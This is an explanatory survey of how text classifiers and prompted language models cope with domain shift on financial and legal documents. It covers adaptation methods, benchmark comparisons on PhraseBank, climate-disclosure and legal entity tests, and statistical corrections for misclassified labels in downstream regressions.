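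Pooling entity collections is harder because they are labelled with different types of entity. If only people, organisations and places are labelled in a collection, a tagger trained on it would learn that dates are not entities. Graehl's tagger therefore treats unlabelled text as a negative example only for the types that the collection covers. With this rule, adding four human-labelled collections to the model-labelled text raised F1 by ten points on human-labelled tests and made essentially no difference on model-labelled ones. But the human-labelled tests were held-out parts of the same four collections, so the gain largely shows that the tagger had learned how their annotators labelled text.

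### What adaptation costs and when it does harm

| Method | What it needs | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt word list | Many filings and a general word list | The general list is wrong about most words in a neighbourhood |
| Continued pre-training | Unlabelled text close to the task | The text comes from the wrong domain, or from the wrong part of the right one |
| Finance or legal encoder | A download | Its training data included the test sentences, so the score is too high |
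| Adversarial training or discrepancy loss | Unlabelled target text during training | Classes occur in different proportions, or the encoder already suits the domain |
| Pseudo-labels | A classifier that is usually right when confident | Confident labels are wrong, or a class is missing |
| Labelled target text | Annotators and a codebook | The labels follow rules that the user does not share |
| Pooled sources | Several labelled collections | Their rules conflict, or they leave different things unmarked |

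Extra pre-training on unsuitable text can make a classifier much worse. In Gururangan and colleagues' experiment, pre-training on computer-science papers cut the score for detecting partisan news by 10 points. Text from the right domain can also lower scores. RoBERTa scored 81.9% on chemical–protein relations without extra pre-training, and 80.4% after pre-training on sentences from a different biomedical task. Similarly, an encoder adapted to the risk factors in an annual report may not suit the notes to the accounts.

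Continued pre-training on a whole domain takes the most computation of these methods. Gururangan and colleagues' biomedical run used 47 GB of text and 12,500 training steps on a set of Google's AI chips. Pre-training on the task's own text was nearly 60 times faster, but with 500 labels it raised the score on medical abstracts by only 0.5 points, compared with 3.2 points for pre-training on the whole domain. A good compromise is to pre-train on sentences from the large collection that resemble the task's own, which took 24 MB of text and raised the score by 2.4 points.

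Pre-training is much less worthwhile once labels are available. Graehl mixed hidden-word prediction into the tagger's supervised training and found no clear gain. It also made each training step 41% slower when 15% of the examples were for hidden-word prediction.

As of 2026, computing costs rarely prevent users from adapting BERT-type models. One full training run of Graehl's tagger takes 2.3 hours on a rented chip and costs about $5. Having a language model label the 49,812 texts that Graehl added for the final version would cost about $53. The main expense is paying people to label a few hundred target sentences by hand, which the user still needs to find out whether any of these methods helped.

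## Do large language models remove the problem?

A large language model can make much of this work unnecessary. It can classify a sentence by following a written instruction, called a prompt, so nobody has to train it on film reviews or news before running it on 10-Ks. In published tests, prompted models do far better than dictionaries and about as well as some classifiers built for finance. But they still make many mistakes, especially where the annotators followed rules that the prompt left out. Labelled examples also help them much less when they come from a different kind of document than the one being classified.

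### What a written instruction changes

A fine-tuned classifier estimates $p_S(y \mid x)$, the labelling rule it learned from its source labels. A prompted model estimates $p(y \mid x, c)$, so its answer also depends on the instruction, $c$. The user can add a neutral class to $c$, or tell the model to judge news as an investor would, without labelling any sentences. Covariate shift is probably smaller too, because these models' pre-training text is far larger and more varied than BERT's and probably includes many public filings.

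However, $c$ rarely contains the whole rule. PhraseBank's annotators had to separate good news from "company glitter", and a prompt that lists only "positive, neutral or negative" leaves the model to infer that distinction. Pre-training on much of the web may also have included a public test set with its labels, which would make the model's score on that set a poor guide to its accuracy on new filings.

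Small changes to the prompt also affect accuracy, and the effect varies by model. Gyawali and colleagues asked four models about single 10-K sentences, with and without the company's whole MD&A section as background. Without labelled examples, the extra text made Google's Gemma 3 more accurate and Mistral Small less accurate, and it did little for the other two. Across 10-Ks and earnings calls, accuracy was about 4 points higher when the examples spelled out the reasoning than when they gave only the label. A user without any labelled filings cannot test which prompt works best.

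### Twelve tools on the same news sentences

Bisharat and Hean ran twelve sentiment tools on 2,264 PhraseBank sentences. Three were dictionaries, five were BERT-type models for finance, and four were small open language models given the same short prompt with no examples. They later added Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. The figures are percentages, and the number after a language model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

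| Tool | Kind | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | Dictionary | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| VADER | Dictionary | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Finance dictionary | Dictionary | 64.3 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 3 (1) | Language model | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | Language model | 82.3 | 81.8 |
| Mistral (7) | Language model | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| FinBERT-Tone | Finance model | 91.7 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | Language model | 92.1 | 90.7 |
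| Claude Opus 4.5 | Language model | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| FinBERT | Finance model | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| FinancialBERT | Finance model | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa-Financial | Finance model | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large-Financial | Finance model | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The near-perfect scores at the bottom are misleading because the developers of the last two models had fine-tuned them on PhraseBank, as Araci had done with FinBERT. The fairer comparison is between FinBERT-Tone and Qwen 2.5, a small model from Alibaba. Qwen, which nobody had trained specifically for financial sentiment, got about nine more sentences right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

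This is good evidence that a small general model can replace a finance-specific one on clear-cut news sentences, but weaker evidence about anything harder. Bisharat and Hean used only the sentences on which every annotator agreed, fewer than half of the 4,840 in PhraseBank. That choice excludes the borderline cases between positive and neutral, where a prompted model has to guess the annotators' rule.

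The language models may also have an advantage, because PhraseBank has been public for more than a decade and its sentences and labels could easily be in the pre-training text of Qwen or Claude. The study compares them with FinBERT-Tone as models that had not trained on the benchmark. They were not deliberately fine-tuned on it, but whether they saw it in pre-training is uncertain. Researchers could settle the question by labelling sentences from filings published after a model's pre-training ended and testing the model on them.

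Claude labelled about 34 more sentences correctly than Qwen, a difference that Bisharat and Hean report is not statistically significant. Their test uses only the sentences that one model got right and the other got wrong. A gap of that size would be significant unless the two models made many mistakes on different sentences, so they must have made most of their mistakes on different sentences. The similar scores therefore do not mean that the models are interchangeable, and a user could run both and have a person check the sentences on which they disagree.

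### Scores against earnings and share prices

Bisharat and Hean also tested whether the scores track outcomes that matter to investors. They collected 221 quarterly earnings announcements published by 15 large US companies between 2022 and mid-2026, and scored each press release with every tool. They then compared the scores with the earnings surprise, which is the percentage by which earnings per share differed from analysts' forecasts, and the next-day return, which is the change in the share price from the day of the announcement to the following trading day.

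Several tools' scores rose with the earnings surprise. FinancialBERT had the strongest correlation, and among the general models, Mistral, Llama and Claude had positive correlations. None of the tools' scores tracked next-day returns. The scores were most informative for the largest misses and beats, and much less so when earnings were close to the forecasts.

Finding no link with returns is weak evidence against the tools. With 221 announcements, a correlation must reach about 0.13 to be significant, so the test would usually miss a small real effect. Banks such as JPMorgan Chase usually report before the market opens, so most of the price reaction happens that day and the next-day return leaves it out. A press release can also sound cheerful about results that investors already expected.

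The result shows that accuracy on PhraseBank is a poor basis for choosing between good tools. The earnings test has a large advantage over PhraseBank because its outcomes come from company accounts and analysts' forecasts, so no model could have learned them as sentence labels.

### One task, two kinds of climate disclosure

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of large language models under domain shift, keeping the labels fixed and changing the kind of document. The task was to sort passages under the four headings of the climate-reporting standard drawn up by an international body, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD): governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

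One collection consists of 1,320 passages from companies' annual and sustainability reports, and the other of 593 disclosures that the task force listed as examples. The typical report passage has 436 characters and often mixes climate with ordinary business, while the typical example has 151 and stays on topic. The largest class is strategy among the report passages, at 62%, and risk management among the examples, at 31%.

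Li and colleagues tested eleven models, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, with several kinds of help. All the labelled data came from the annual reports. The table shows how many macro F1 points each kind of help added.

| Help given to the model | Gain on annual reports | Gain on short examples |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the classes | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Eight random labelled passages | 2.9 | 2.3 |
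| Labelled passages with similar wording | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on 800 passages | 14.1 | 3.7 |

Fine-tuning and similar passages helped most on annual reports but lost most of their advantage on the other collection. Definitions carried over best, and random examples kept most of a small gain. A developer who chose a method by testing on annual reports would have picked one of the first two and gained much less than expected on a new kind of document.

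The table overstates the lead of definitions because the starting points differ. Li and colleagues measured the gain from definitions against a prompt with only the class names, but measured the other gains against a prompt that already had a short description of each class. Compared with that second prompt, the longer definitions add 2.3 points on the short examples, the same as random passages.

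Even without help, the models scored higher on the new documents than on annual reports (64% against 59% with short descriptions), because the short examples are easier. A fall in score therefore can't measure domain shift here, and it is better to compare the gains from help. Li and colleagues also reversed the direction for a few of the models, using short examples as the source. In all six comparisons, help from the same kind of document as the test worked better than help from the other kind.

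### Why fine-tuning and similar examples lose their advantage

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. The model's original weight matrices stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small correction to each of them:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ is a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, then $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$. The number $\alpha$ scales the correction. With $r = 16$, the value Li and colleagues used, training changes about 131,000 numbers per matrix, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

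The training prompts contained only the class names, so the model had to learn the meaning of each class from 800 annual-report passages during fine-tuning. It could also learn patterns specific to those passages, such as that "strategy" is usually the right answer. Li and colleagues did not test for this, but the stronger models' results are consistent with it. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters scored 66.1% on the short examples before fine-tuning and 65.2% after it. Its score rose to 67.3% when Li and colleagues put the short class descriptions back into the prompt without changing the fine-tuned weights. The same change improved all four fine-tuned models on the short examples, by 0.4 to 2.4 points.

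Choosing examples by similarity fails for a different reason. A program finds the labelled passages closest in wording to the text being classified and puts them in the prompt. This works if passages with similar wording usually have the same label, which is often true within one collection. For example, two companies' descriptions of a board committee look alike and both belong under governance. Between collections, the closest passage may share only a topic word such as "carbon" with the text, and may have a different label.

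Li and colleagues isolated the cause in a small experiment with two models and 112 texts. Every prompt had two examples from each class, so the right class was never missing. Similar examples of the right class raised accuracy by 16.7 points within one collection but only 9.5 points across collections. Similar examples of the wrong classes lowered it by about the same amount in both cases (9.2 and 10.2 points), so the overall effect fell from a gain of 7.6 points to a loss of 0.7.

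Gyawali and colleagues found that similar examples beat random ones for all four models on 10-K sentences, by 0.3 to 4.4 points. This is consistent with the climate results. Their examples came from earlier 10-Ks by the same two companies as the test sentences. An analyst who has labelled some 10-K sentences can reasonably search them for similar examples when classifying other 10-Ks. An analyst who has only PhraseBank is probably better off with a few random sentences, or with a good definition and no examples.

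### When a longer definition hurts

Li and colleagues used four versions of the prompt to test whether more detailed definitions improve performance. The table gives the average macro F1 of the eleven models, in per cent.

| Definitions in the prompt | Annual reports | Short examples |
|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 55.3 | 60.8 |
| Short official description of each class | 58.5 | 64.3 |
| The same, plus 11 recommended disclosures | 58.5 | 66.6 |
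| The same, plus 27 detailed criteria | 55.4 | 66.4 |

On annual reports, the most detailed class definitions worked no better than the bare class names. One passage describes an $8.4 million fund that the Queensland government set up to help Aboriginal landholders take part in carbon markets. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters correctly classified it as strategy when given the short description, but chose metrics and targets when given the longer definitions, plausibly because the passage contains many amounts and carbon terms that resemble the wording of that class.

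Detail in the prompt helped where the text resembled the definitions. Given the short description, the model classified a short example about testing a portfolio's resilience against energy scenarios as risk management. It classified the example correctly, as strategy, once the prompt included the recommended disclosure on the resilience of a company's strategy. This is one pair of cases, but it fits the averages.

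Li and colleagues' most useful experiment for someone classifying 10-Ks tested new definitions written from 80 labelled annual-report passages, 20 per class, and kept to the same length as the version with 11 recommended disclosures. Averaged over four models, the new definitions scored 63.8% on annual reports, against 56.3% for the official text. On the short examples they scored 2.4 points lower. So the official wording of a standard is not necessarily the best description of how annotators applied it, and a few dozen labelled passages from the target documents can show what is missing. The experiment cannot show whether the gain came from matching the reports' style, their content or the annotators' habits.

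### Examples that teach the wrong cue

Examples can do more harm when the prompt has no definitions. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, asked models to decide between two genres of text, such as a review and a news report. The prompt deliberately did not describe the genres, so the model had to infer the difference from labelled examples. These examples were either about the same topic as the test texts or about other topics.

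GPT-4o was right 90.4% of the time when the examples in the prompt were on the same topic as the test texts, and 68.8% when they were on other topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 84.4% to 75.6%. If the reviews in the prompt are about music and the news is about politics, a model can tell them apart by topic, but that doesn't work when all the test texts are about sport.

Part of the remedy was a prompt that told the model to attend to tone, purpose and sentence structure and to ignore topic. This raised GPT-4o's score with off-topic examples to 76.0%. The same approach worked better on a second task, distinguishing human-written from machine-written text, where it raised GPT-4o's score from 65.2% to 85.2%. That is higher than the 82.8% GPT-4o scored with on-topic examples, but the on-topic test used the basic prompt, and better instructions might have raised that score too.

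Each genre score is based on 250 decisions, and neither task involves financial text. The same problem could easily occur with filings, though. If the negative examples in a prompt all come from drug makers and the positive ones from software companies, a model could learn to treat "cancer" as bad news, an error also found in the Harvard word list. An instruction to ignore the company's industry would be easy to try.

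### Names in financial and legal documents

Prompting a model helps with entity tagging because the user can list any types of name, including ones that no training set covers, but the results depend heavily on the types listed.

*Financial Named Entity Recognition* (Lu and Huo, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 on the financial news articles that Shah and colleagues had labelled. Given only an instruction to find persons, organisations and locations, the largest version tested of each model scored 78% to 79%, averaged over the types and weighted by frequency. Adding five examples raised this to between 82% and 84%. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on articles from the same set, scored 88%. Organisations were again the hardest type, with scores of 71% to 73% for the three large models without examples and 84% for RoBERTa.

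Lu and Huo sorted the language models' mistakes by hand. About 26% were pronouns and general phrases, such as "German car makers" tagged as an organisation, and another 10% were words for nationality, such as "British" tagged as a location. Some annotation schemes count pronouns and descriptions as entities, so tagging them only breaks a rule that was missing from the prompt. Adding a sentence to the prompt might have prevented many of these mistakes, but Lu and Huo did not test this. Other errors, such as tagging "Google Maps" as an organisation, are unrelated to missing rules.

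Brinner and colleagues also tested examples and fine-tuning in German. On the fund prospectuses, the three open models scored 62% to 65% with definitions alone and 69% to 71% with five examples. LoRA fine-tuning on 758 labelled sentences raised their scores to between 83% and 87%. Even models released in 2026 therefore gained about 20 points from fine-tuning on a few hundred suitable sentences.

Legal text was much harder. On German court decisions with 16 entity types, the four models scored 22% to 31% from definitions alone. On documents about public services, where the types include the deadline, the condition and the main actor in a procedure, they scored 15% to 18%. Fine-tuning on more than 10,000 labelled sentences raised the three open models to only 31% to 37%. These types describe the role a phrase plays, and annotators may well have disagreed about them too.

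Roles and legal functions also cause difficulty in *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026), which tested models on marking references to treaties, resolutions, court cases and other legal sources in judgments and UN Security Council resolutions. A resolution is easy to spot from its number, but whether a "declaration" is a binding treaty depends on its legal effect, which the sentence may not mention. Every language model received a full glossary of the seven types of legal source, and some prompts added five examples. The table gives micro F1 in per cent, with exact boundaries required.

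| Model | Glossary only | Glossary and five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7 | 86.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 84.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6 | 81.1 |

A multilingual version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on about 2,100 sentences, scored 84.9%. GLiNER, a small ready-made tagger that accepts any list of entity types but cannot use a glossary, scored only 24.3%. With almost no labelled data, the newer language models roughly matched the fine-tuned RoBERTa.

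The examples helped most with the types defined by legal function. On non-binding instruments, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 17.5% to 70.8%, although the test set has only 37 of these, so the exact figures are uncertain. Skura and colleagues picked the examples by hand to show the boundaries between types, and took them from the same collection as the test set. Random examples, or examples from another court, would probably have helped less.

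Claude Opus 4.6 may have had an advantage because it wrote the first draft of the answer key, and human annotators left 90% of the names in the final key as it had drafted them. GPT-5.5 had no such help and scored only 1.2 points lower, so the advantage cannot explain much of the overall result. A generative model also does not solve the problem of knowing which names to trust, given what Zheng and colleagues found about small taggers' confidence on unfamiliar text.

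### How much newer models might change

Developers have released stronger models since these studies ran, and some of the evidence is already old.

| Study | Newest models tested | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Roussinov and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 | 2024 |
| Lu and Huo | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 | 2024 |
| Gyawali and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 |
| Bisharat and Hean | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 |
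| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5 | February 2026 |
| Brinner and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 | 2026 |
| Skura and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 |

The 2024 models are at least two years older than those on sale in December 2026, so the size of their errors should count for little now. GPT-4o's 22-point drop on off-topic examples shows that the effect exists, but it may be much smaller in a current model. Several of the more recent studies used small or cheap models to save money or protect privacy, so they also understate what the best models of their time could do.

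Newer models help when the older ones are weak. On the short climate disclosures, with the short class descriptions, scores for Qwen's models of 7 to 9 billion parameters rose from 57% to 62% to 66% over three generations between September 2024 and February 2026. The strongest models showed no such trend. GPT-4o, from May 2024, and GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, both scored 67.9%. In the legal test, Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than Opus 4.6.

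Scores probably plateau because the remaining errors depend on the annotators' conventions, which a more capable model cannot work out from a short prompt. Li and colleagues raised scores by several points without changing the model by using definitions they wrote from labelled passages, which supports this explanation. Ambiguous sentences and mistakes in the answer keys would also produce a plateau, and none of these studies measured how much of the remaining error comes from each cause. Nobody appears to have published a test of the strongest models of late 2026 on 10-K sentences that people labelled independently.

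## What happens to conclusions drawn from misclassified text?

Researchers usually want to know what share of a filing is bad news, whether that share has risen since last year, or whether companies with gloomier filings go on to earn less. They seldom need the label of any single sentence. When labels are combined to answer these questions, some errors cancel out and others add up, and researchers cannot tell from the tool's accuracy which to expect.

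### Recall divided by precision

Suppose a tool correctly labels $TP$ sentences positive, wrongly labels $FP$ others positive, and misses $FN$ positive ones. Then

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{TP/(TP+FN)}{TP/(TP+FP)} = \frac{TP+FP}{TP+FN} = \frac{\text{predicted share}}{\text{true share}}$$

In Azimi and Agrawal's hand-labelled sample of 10-K sentences, the finance dictionary labelled 21.6% of sentences positive, but the true share was 7.9%. It therefore overstated the number of positive sentences about 2.7 times, which is consistent with its recall of 68% and precision of 25% for that class. It labelled 46.0% of sentences negative, but the true share was 23.9%, an overstatement of 1.9 times. The sample contained an unusually large number of dictionary words, so these factors could differ on an ordinary page of a 10-K.

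Naive Bayes, which ignores word order, had a recall of 47% and a precision of 43% on positive sentences. It labelled 8.7% of the sentences positive, close to the true 7.8%, because the positive sentences it missed nearly offset the neutral and negative ones it wrongly included. Someone who checked only the total would think it a good classifier, even though more than half of its positive labels were wrong.

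### Trends and comparisons

Let $r$ be the recall, $\pi$ the true share of positive sentences, and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is the share of all other sentences that the tool labels positive. The observed share is then

$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + (r-f)\,\pi$$

For the dictionary, $r$ is 68.4% and $f$ is 17.6%. A filing with no positive sentences would therefore show a positive share of 17.6%. If the true share doubled from 5% to 10%, the observed share would rise by only an eighth, from 20.1% to 22.7%, so the dictionary would overstate the share and understate its growth.

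That calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same. Suppose 8% of sentences are positive in each of two industries, but the dictionary's false-positive rate is 17.6% in one and 22% in the other because steelmakers often describe the "exceptional hardness" of their alloys. The observed shares would be 21.7% and 25.7%, and the researcher would report a difference in tone that does not exist. The same problem can affect comparisons between years. If a new accounting rule adds policy statements full of dictionary words to every filing, the measured tone changes even if the companies' prospects stay the same.

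### Random and correlated errors in a regression

Finance papers mostly use tone as a predictor in a regression, which estimates how an outcome $y$, such as a stock return, varies with it. Write the measured tone as $m = t + u$, where $t$ is the true tone and $u$ the error. With one predictor and a large sample, the estimated slope is

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t,y) + \mathrm{Cov}(u,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)}$$

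If the error is unrelated to both the true tone and the outcome, $\mathrm{Cov}(u,y)$ is zero and the error only makes $\mathrm{Var}(m)$ larger, so the slope shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign. This attenuation may be one reason Bisharat and Hean found no link between tone scores and next-day returns after earnings announcements. If the error is correlated with the outcome, $\mathrm{Cov}(u,y)$ shifts the slope, which can create a false effect or reverse a real one.

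Loughran and McDonald expected the Harvard list to cause both kinds of error, with accounting words adding noise and industry words such as "mine" creating false effects. If metal prices collapsed one year, mining shares would fall while mining companies' filings contained "mine" as often as ever. In a regression on Harvard negative words, gloomy wording could then appear to predict poor returns.

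Their regressions are consistent with attenuation. They modeled each company's return relative to the market over the four days from its filing date, controlling for company size, industry and several other features. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of negative words was associated with a return about 0.11 percentage points lower when the words were counted with the finance list, and 0.06 points lower with the Harvard list (calculated from the published coefficients). Only the finance list's effect was statistically significant.

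Loughran and McDonald also tried a formula that gives less weight to common words. For a word that occurs $n$ times in a filing and appears in $d$ of the $N$ filings, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1+\ln n}{1+\ln a}\,\ln\frac{N}{d}$$

where $a$ is the average word count in the filing. "Loss" appears in more than 90% of filings, so the last factor cuts its weight by over nine tenths. With these weights the two lists had almost identical effects, both significant. The formula mutes noisy words such as "costs", but it can give extra weight to a word that only one industry uses, so it offers little protection against "mine". The industry controls help there, though only with average differences between industries. A drug maker that works on cancer would still look gloomier than one that works on allergies.

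### When positive tone predicts lower profits

Azimi and Agrawal ran the same regressions with tone measured by their neural network, by Naive Bayes and by the finance dictionary. The dictionary measure was the share of listed words in the whole filing, and the other two were shares of sentences. The table shows the percentage-point change in next year's return on assets (profit as a percentage of assets) associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in tone, across 53,830 filings.

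| Measure | Negative tone | Positive tone |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | −2.8 | +1.7 |
| Naive Bayes | −2.6 | +1.2 |
| Finance dictionary | −1.7 | −1.6 |

By the dictionary's scores, companies that write more positively earn less the following year. All six effects are statistically significant, so a researcher using only the dictionary would have had no warning of a problem.

By a rough calculation, random error can explain the dictionary's result for negative tone but not for positive tone. Random error shrinks the effect of one standard deviation by a factor equal to the correlation between the measure and the truth. The dictionary's negative measure has a correlation of 0.56 with the network's. If the network were always right, the dictionary should show an effect of about −1.6, which is close to the −1.7 it does show. For positive tone, the correlation is 0.51, so the dictionary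 should show about +0.9, but it shows −1.6, and random error does not reverse the sign of an effect.

So the dictionary's errors on positive words must be related to profits. Azimi and Agrawal attributed the result to inaccurate measurement but did not test the source of the error. One plausible source is companies that lose money and write many sentences such as "There can be no assurance that we will be successful". Industry seems to account for part of the dictionary's effect, which shrank from −1.5 to −0.7 once the regression compared companies within the same industry. The network's effect shrank less, from +1.6 to +1.2.

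The dictionary also gives the wrong sign for other outcomes. Positive tone, as measured by the network, goes with higher operating cash flow and smaller cash reserves the next year, but the dictionary's measure reverses both relationships. The network's measure of positive tone also goes with a gain of 0.07 points in returns around the filing date, while the dictionary's shows no relationship.

Azimi and Agrawal chose the network for its accuracy on labelled sentences before they ran any regression, which avoided the circularity of preferring it because its results make more sense. The network still misses about three in ten positive sentences, and nobody knows whether those misses are related to profits too.

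### Correcting a share with known error rates

Solving the equation for the observed share gives an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Azimi and Agrawal's first table gives separate confusion counts for the 8,000 training sentences and the 1,500 test sentences, so the formula can be tested on different sentences from those used to estimate the error rates. On the training sentences, the network's recall for the positive class was 69.2% and its false-positive rate was 1.5%. It labelled 7.5% of the test sentences positive, which the formula corrects to $(7.5-1.5)/(0.692-0.015)$, or 8.8%. The true share was 8.4%, so the correction cut the error from 0.9 points to 0.4.

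The formula is valid only if $r$ and $f$ are the same in the new text as in the text used to measure them. That holds under pure label shift but can fail even between two samples of 10-K sentences. The dictionary's false-positive rate of 17.6%, for example, comes from a sample rich in dictionary words. Many sentences in an ordinary filing contain no listed word, so the dictionary could plausibly label only 10% of the filing's sentences positive. The formula would then estimate an impossible true share of −15%.

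Applying a film-review classifier to other kinds of text can do more harm because the answer may look reasonable. The DistilBERT classifier has a recall of 93% and a false-positive rate of 11% on reviews. In a hypothetical filing, 5% of sentences are positive, 12% are negative and 83% are neutral. If the classifier keeps its review error rates on the positive and negative sentences but labels half of the neutral ones positive, it would label 47% of the filing positive. The correction formula with the review rates would lower this only to 44%, about nine times the true share.

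The subtraction in the denominator also magnifies uncertainty. For the dictionary, $r-f$ is 0.51, so every margin of error on $q$ roughly doubles.

Another correction, the expectation–maximisation (EM) method, needs only probabilities from the target, not labels. It starts from a guess at the class shares, adjusts each sentence's probabilities with Lemberger and Panico's formula for label shift, averages them to get new shares, and repeats until the shares settle. A language model not trained on the task has no source shares to start from, so Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, used the model's average prediction on a set of development texts instead.

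They tested EM on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option the user supplies. They resampled labelled test sets, including PhraseBank, so that only the class frequencies changed. On PhraseBank, EM lowered Jev's calibration error under shift by 2.7 points, but recalibrating on labelled examples lowered it much further. EM started from a poor estimate, because the models' average predictions on PhraseBank were far from the real class shares. Moving from news to 10-Ks would be a harder test.

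### Adding a random gold sample

Two newer methods avoid borrowed error rates by combining machine labels for the whole collection with a gold standard drawn at random from it.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure the tool's bias on the gold sample and subtract it. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the tool labels sentence $i$ positive and 0 if not, and let $y_i$ be the human label on the same scale. With $N$ machine-labelled sentences and a separate gold sample of $n$, the estimate is

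$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(m_j - y_j)$$

Suppose that the dictionary labels 21.6% of 100,000 sentences positive. In a random 500, it labels 110 positive and people label 40. The bias is 70 in 500, or 14 points, and the estimate is 7.6%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{m-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{m-y}$ is the variance of the tool's errors and $\sigma^2_m$ that of its labels. When $N$ is large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the errors. The method therefore gives valid intervals with any tool, but beats the gold sample alone only if the tool's errors vary less than the labels themselves.

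When the text label is the outcome in a regression, the method first computes the slope from the machine labels. It then regresses the tool's errors on the same predictors in the gold sample and subtracts the resulting slope from the first. If a tool overstates positive tone in one industry, this step removes the false difference between industries.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a close relative, design-based supervised learning (DSL). It first trains a model $\hat g$ on the gold sample to predict the human label from the machine label and other features of the document. It then gives every document a corrected outcome:

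$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{s_i}\,(y_i - \hat g_i)$$

$R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled document $i$ and 0 if not, and $s_i$ is the probability with which the researcher sampled it. Suppose people label one sentence in 100. A quarter of the sentences that the dictionary labels positive are actually positive, so $\hat g$ is 0.25 for each of them. A sentence that nobody checked keeps 0.25. A checked one gets 75.25 if it is positive and −24.75 if it is not. These values make no sense for a single sentence, but they average 0.25. If $\hat g$ were wrong, say 0.60, the checked sentences would still bring the average back to 0.25. The researcher then uses the corrected outcomes in an ordinary regression. To avoid overfitting, the method splits the data into parts and corrects each part with a model trained on the others.

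The table shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, on the share of positive sentences when each method is applied to the finance dictionary and the neural network. The margins are calculated from Azimi and Agrawal's confusion counts for 500 gold sentences and 100,000 machine-labelled ones.

| Tool | Gold sample alone | Prediction-powered | DSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance dictionary | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
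| Neural network | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

With prediction-powered inference, using the dictionary gives a worse estimate than ignoring it. DSL uses the gold sample to estimate how informative the dictionary labels are, so it still gains slightly from them, though the DSL figures leave out the uncertainty from training $\hat g$. The network improves the estimate under both methods. With prediction-powered inference, its margin of error matches what about 930 gold sentences would give on their own.

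Published gains also vary widely. In six applications, none of which involved text, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 15% to 60% fewer labels to detect an effect with prediction-powered inference than with labelled data alone. The applications ranged from galaxies to health insurance. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), by a different group, compared the method with an earlier correction and with uncorrected predictions, and only the prediction-powered intervals were reliable without very strong assumptions.

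Egami and colleagues did test text. In a simulation with 90% accurate labels, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. On real data, they used a language model that detected misinformation with 78% accuracy. The resulting estimate of misinformation's share was off by 9 points, and the intervals contained the true value in only 0.6% of trials. With 100 gold labels, DSL removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the gold labels alone, so the machine labels added only a little precision.

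Both guarantees require a gold sample drawn from the documents under study with known probabilities. A researcher can easily draw one from a fixed archive of 10-Ks but cannot draw one from next year's filings. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow a gold sample from elsewhere if only the mix of texts or only the class shares differ, but the researcher has to know which of the two applies. The gold labels also have to follow the right rule, or both methods will give very precise estimates of the wrong quantity.

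Another important limit in finance is that DSL and the regression procedures for prediction-powered inference treat the text label as the outcome. Loughran and McDonald, and Azimi and Agrawal, instead use tone as a predictor, a case that Egami and colleagues leave to other methods. An analyst could reverse the question and ask whether companies that later earned more had a higher share of positive sentences.

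*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests a gold sample of 5–10% of the collection. A percentage is a poor guide for filings, because the margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of gold labels. Azimi and Agrawal's 10-Ks contain about 220 million sentences, so a 5% sample would be 11 million.

### Findings that depend on the model or prompt

Two tools with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, so the results of a regression can depend on which one the researcher picked. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a language model as implicitly choosing an error profile, and finds that even the strongest models persistently disagree.

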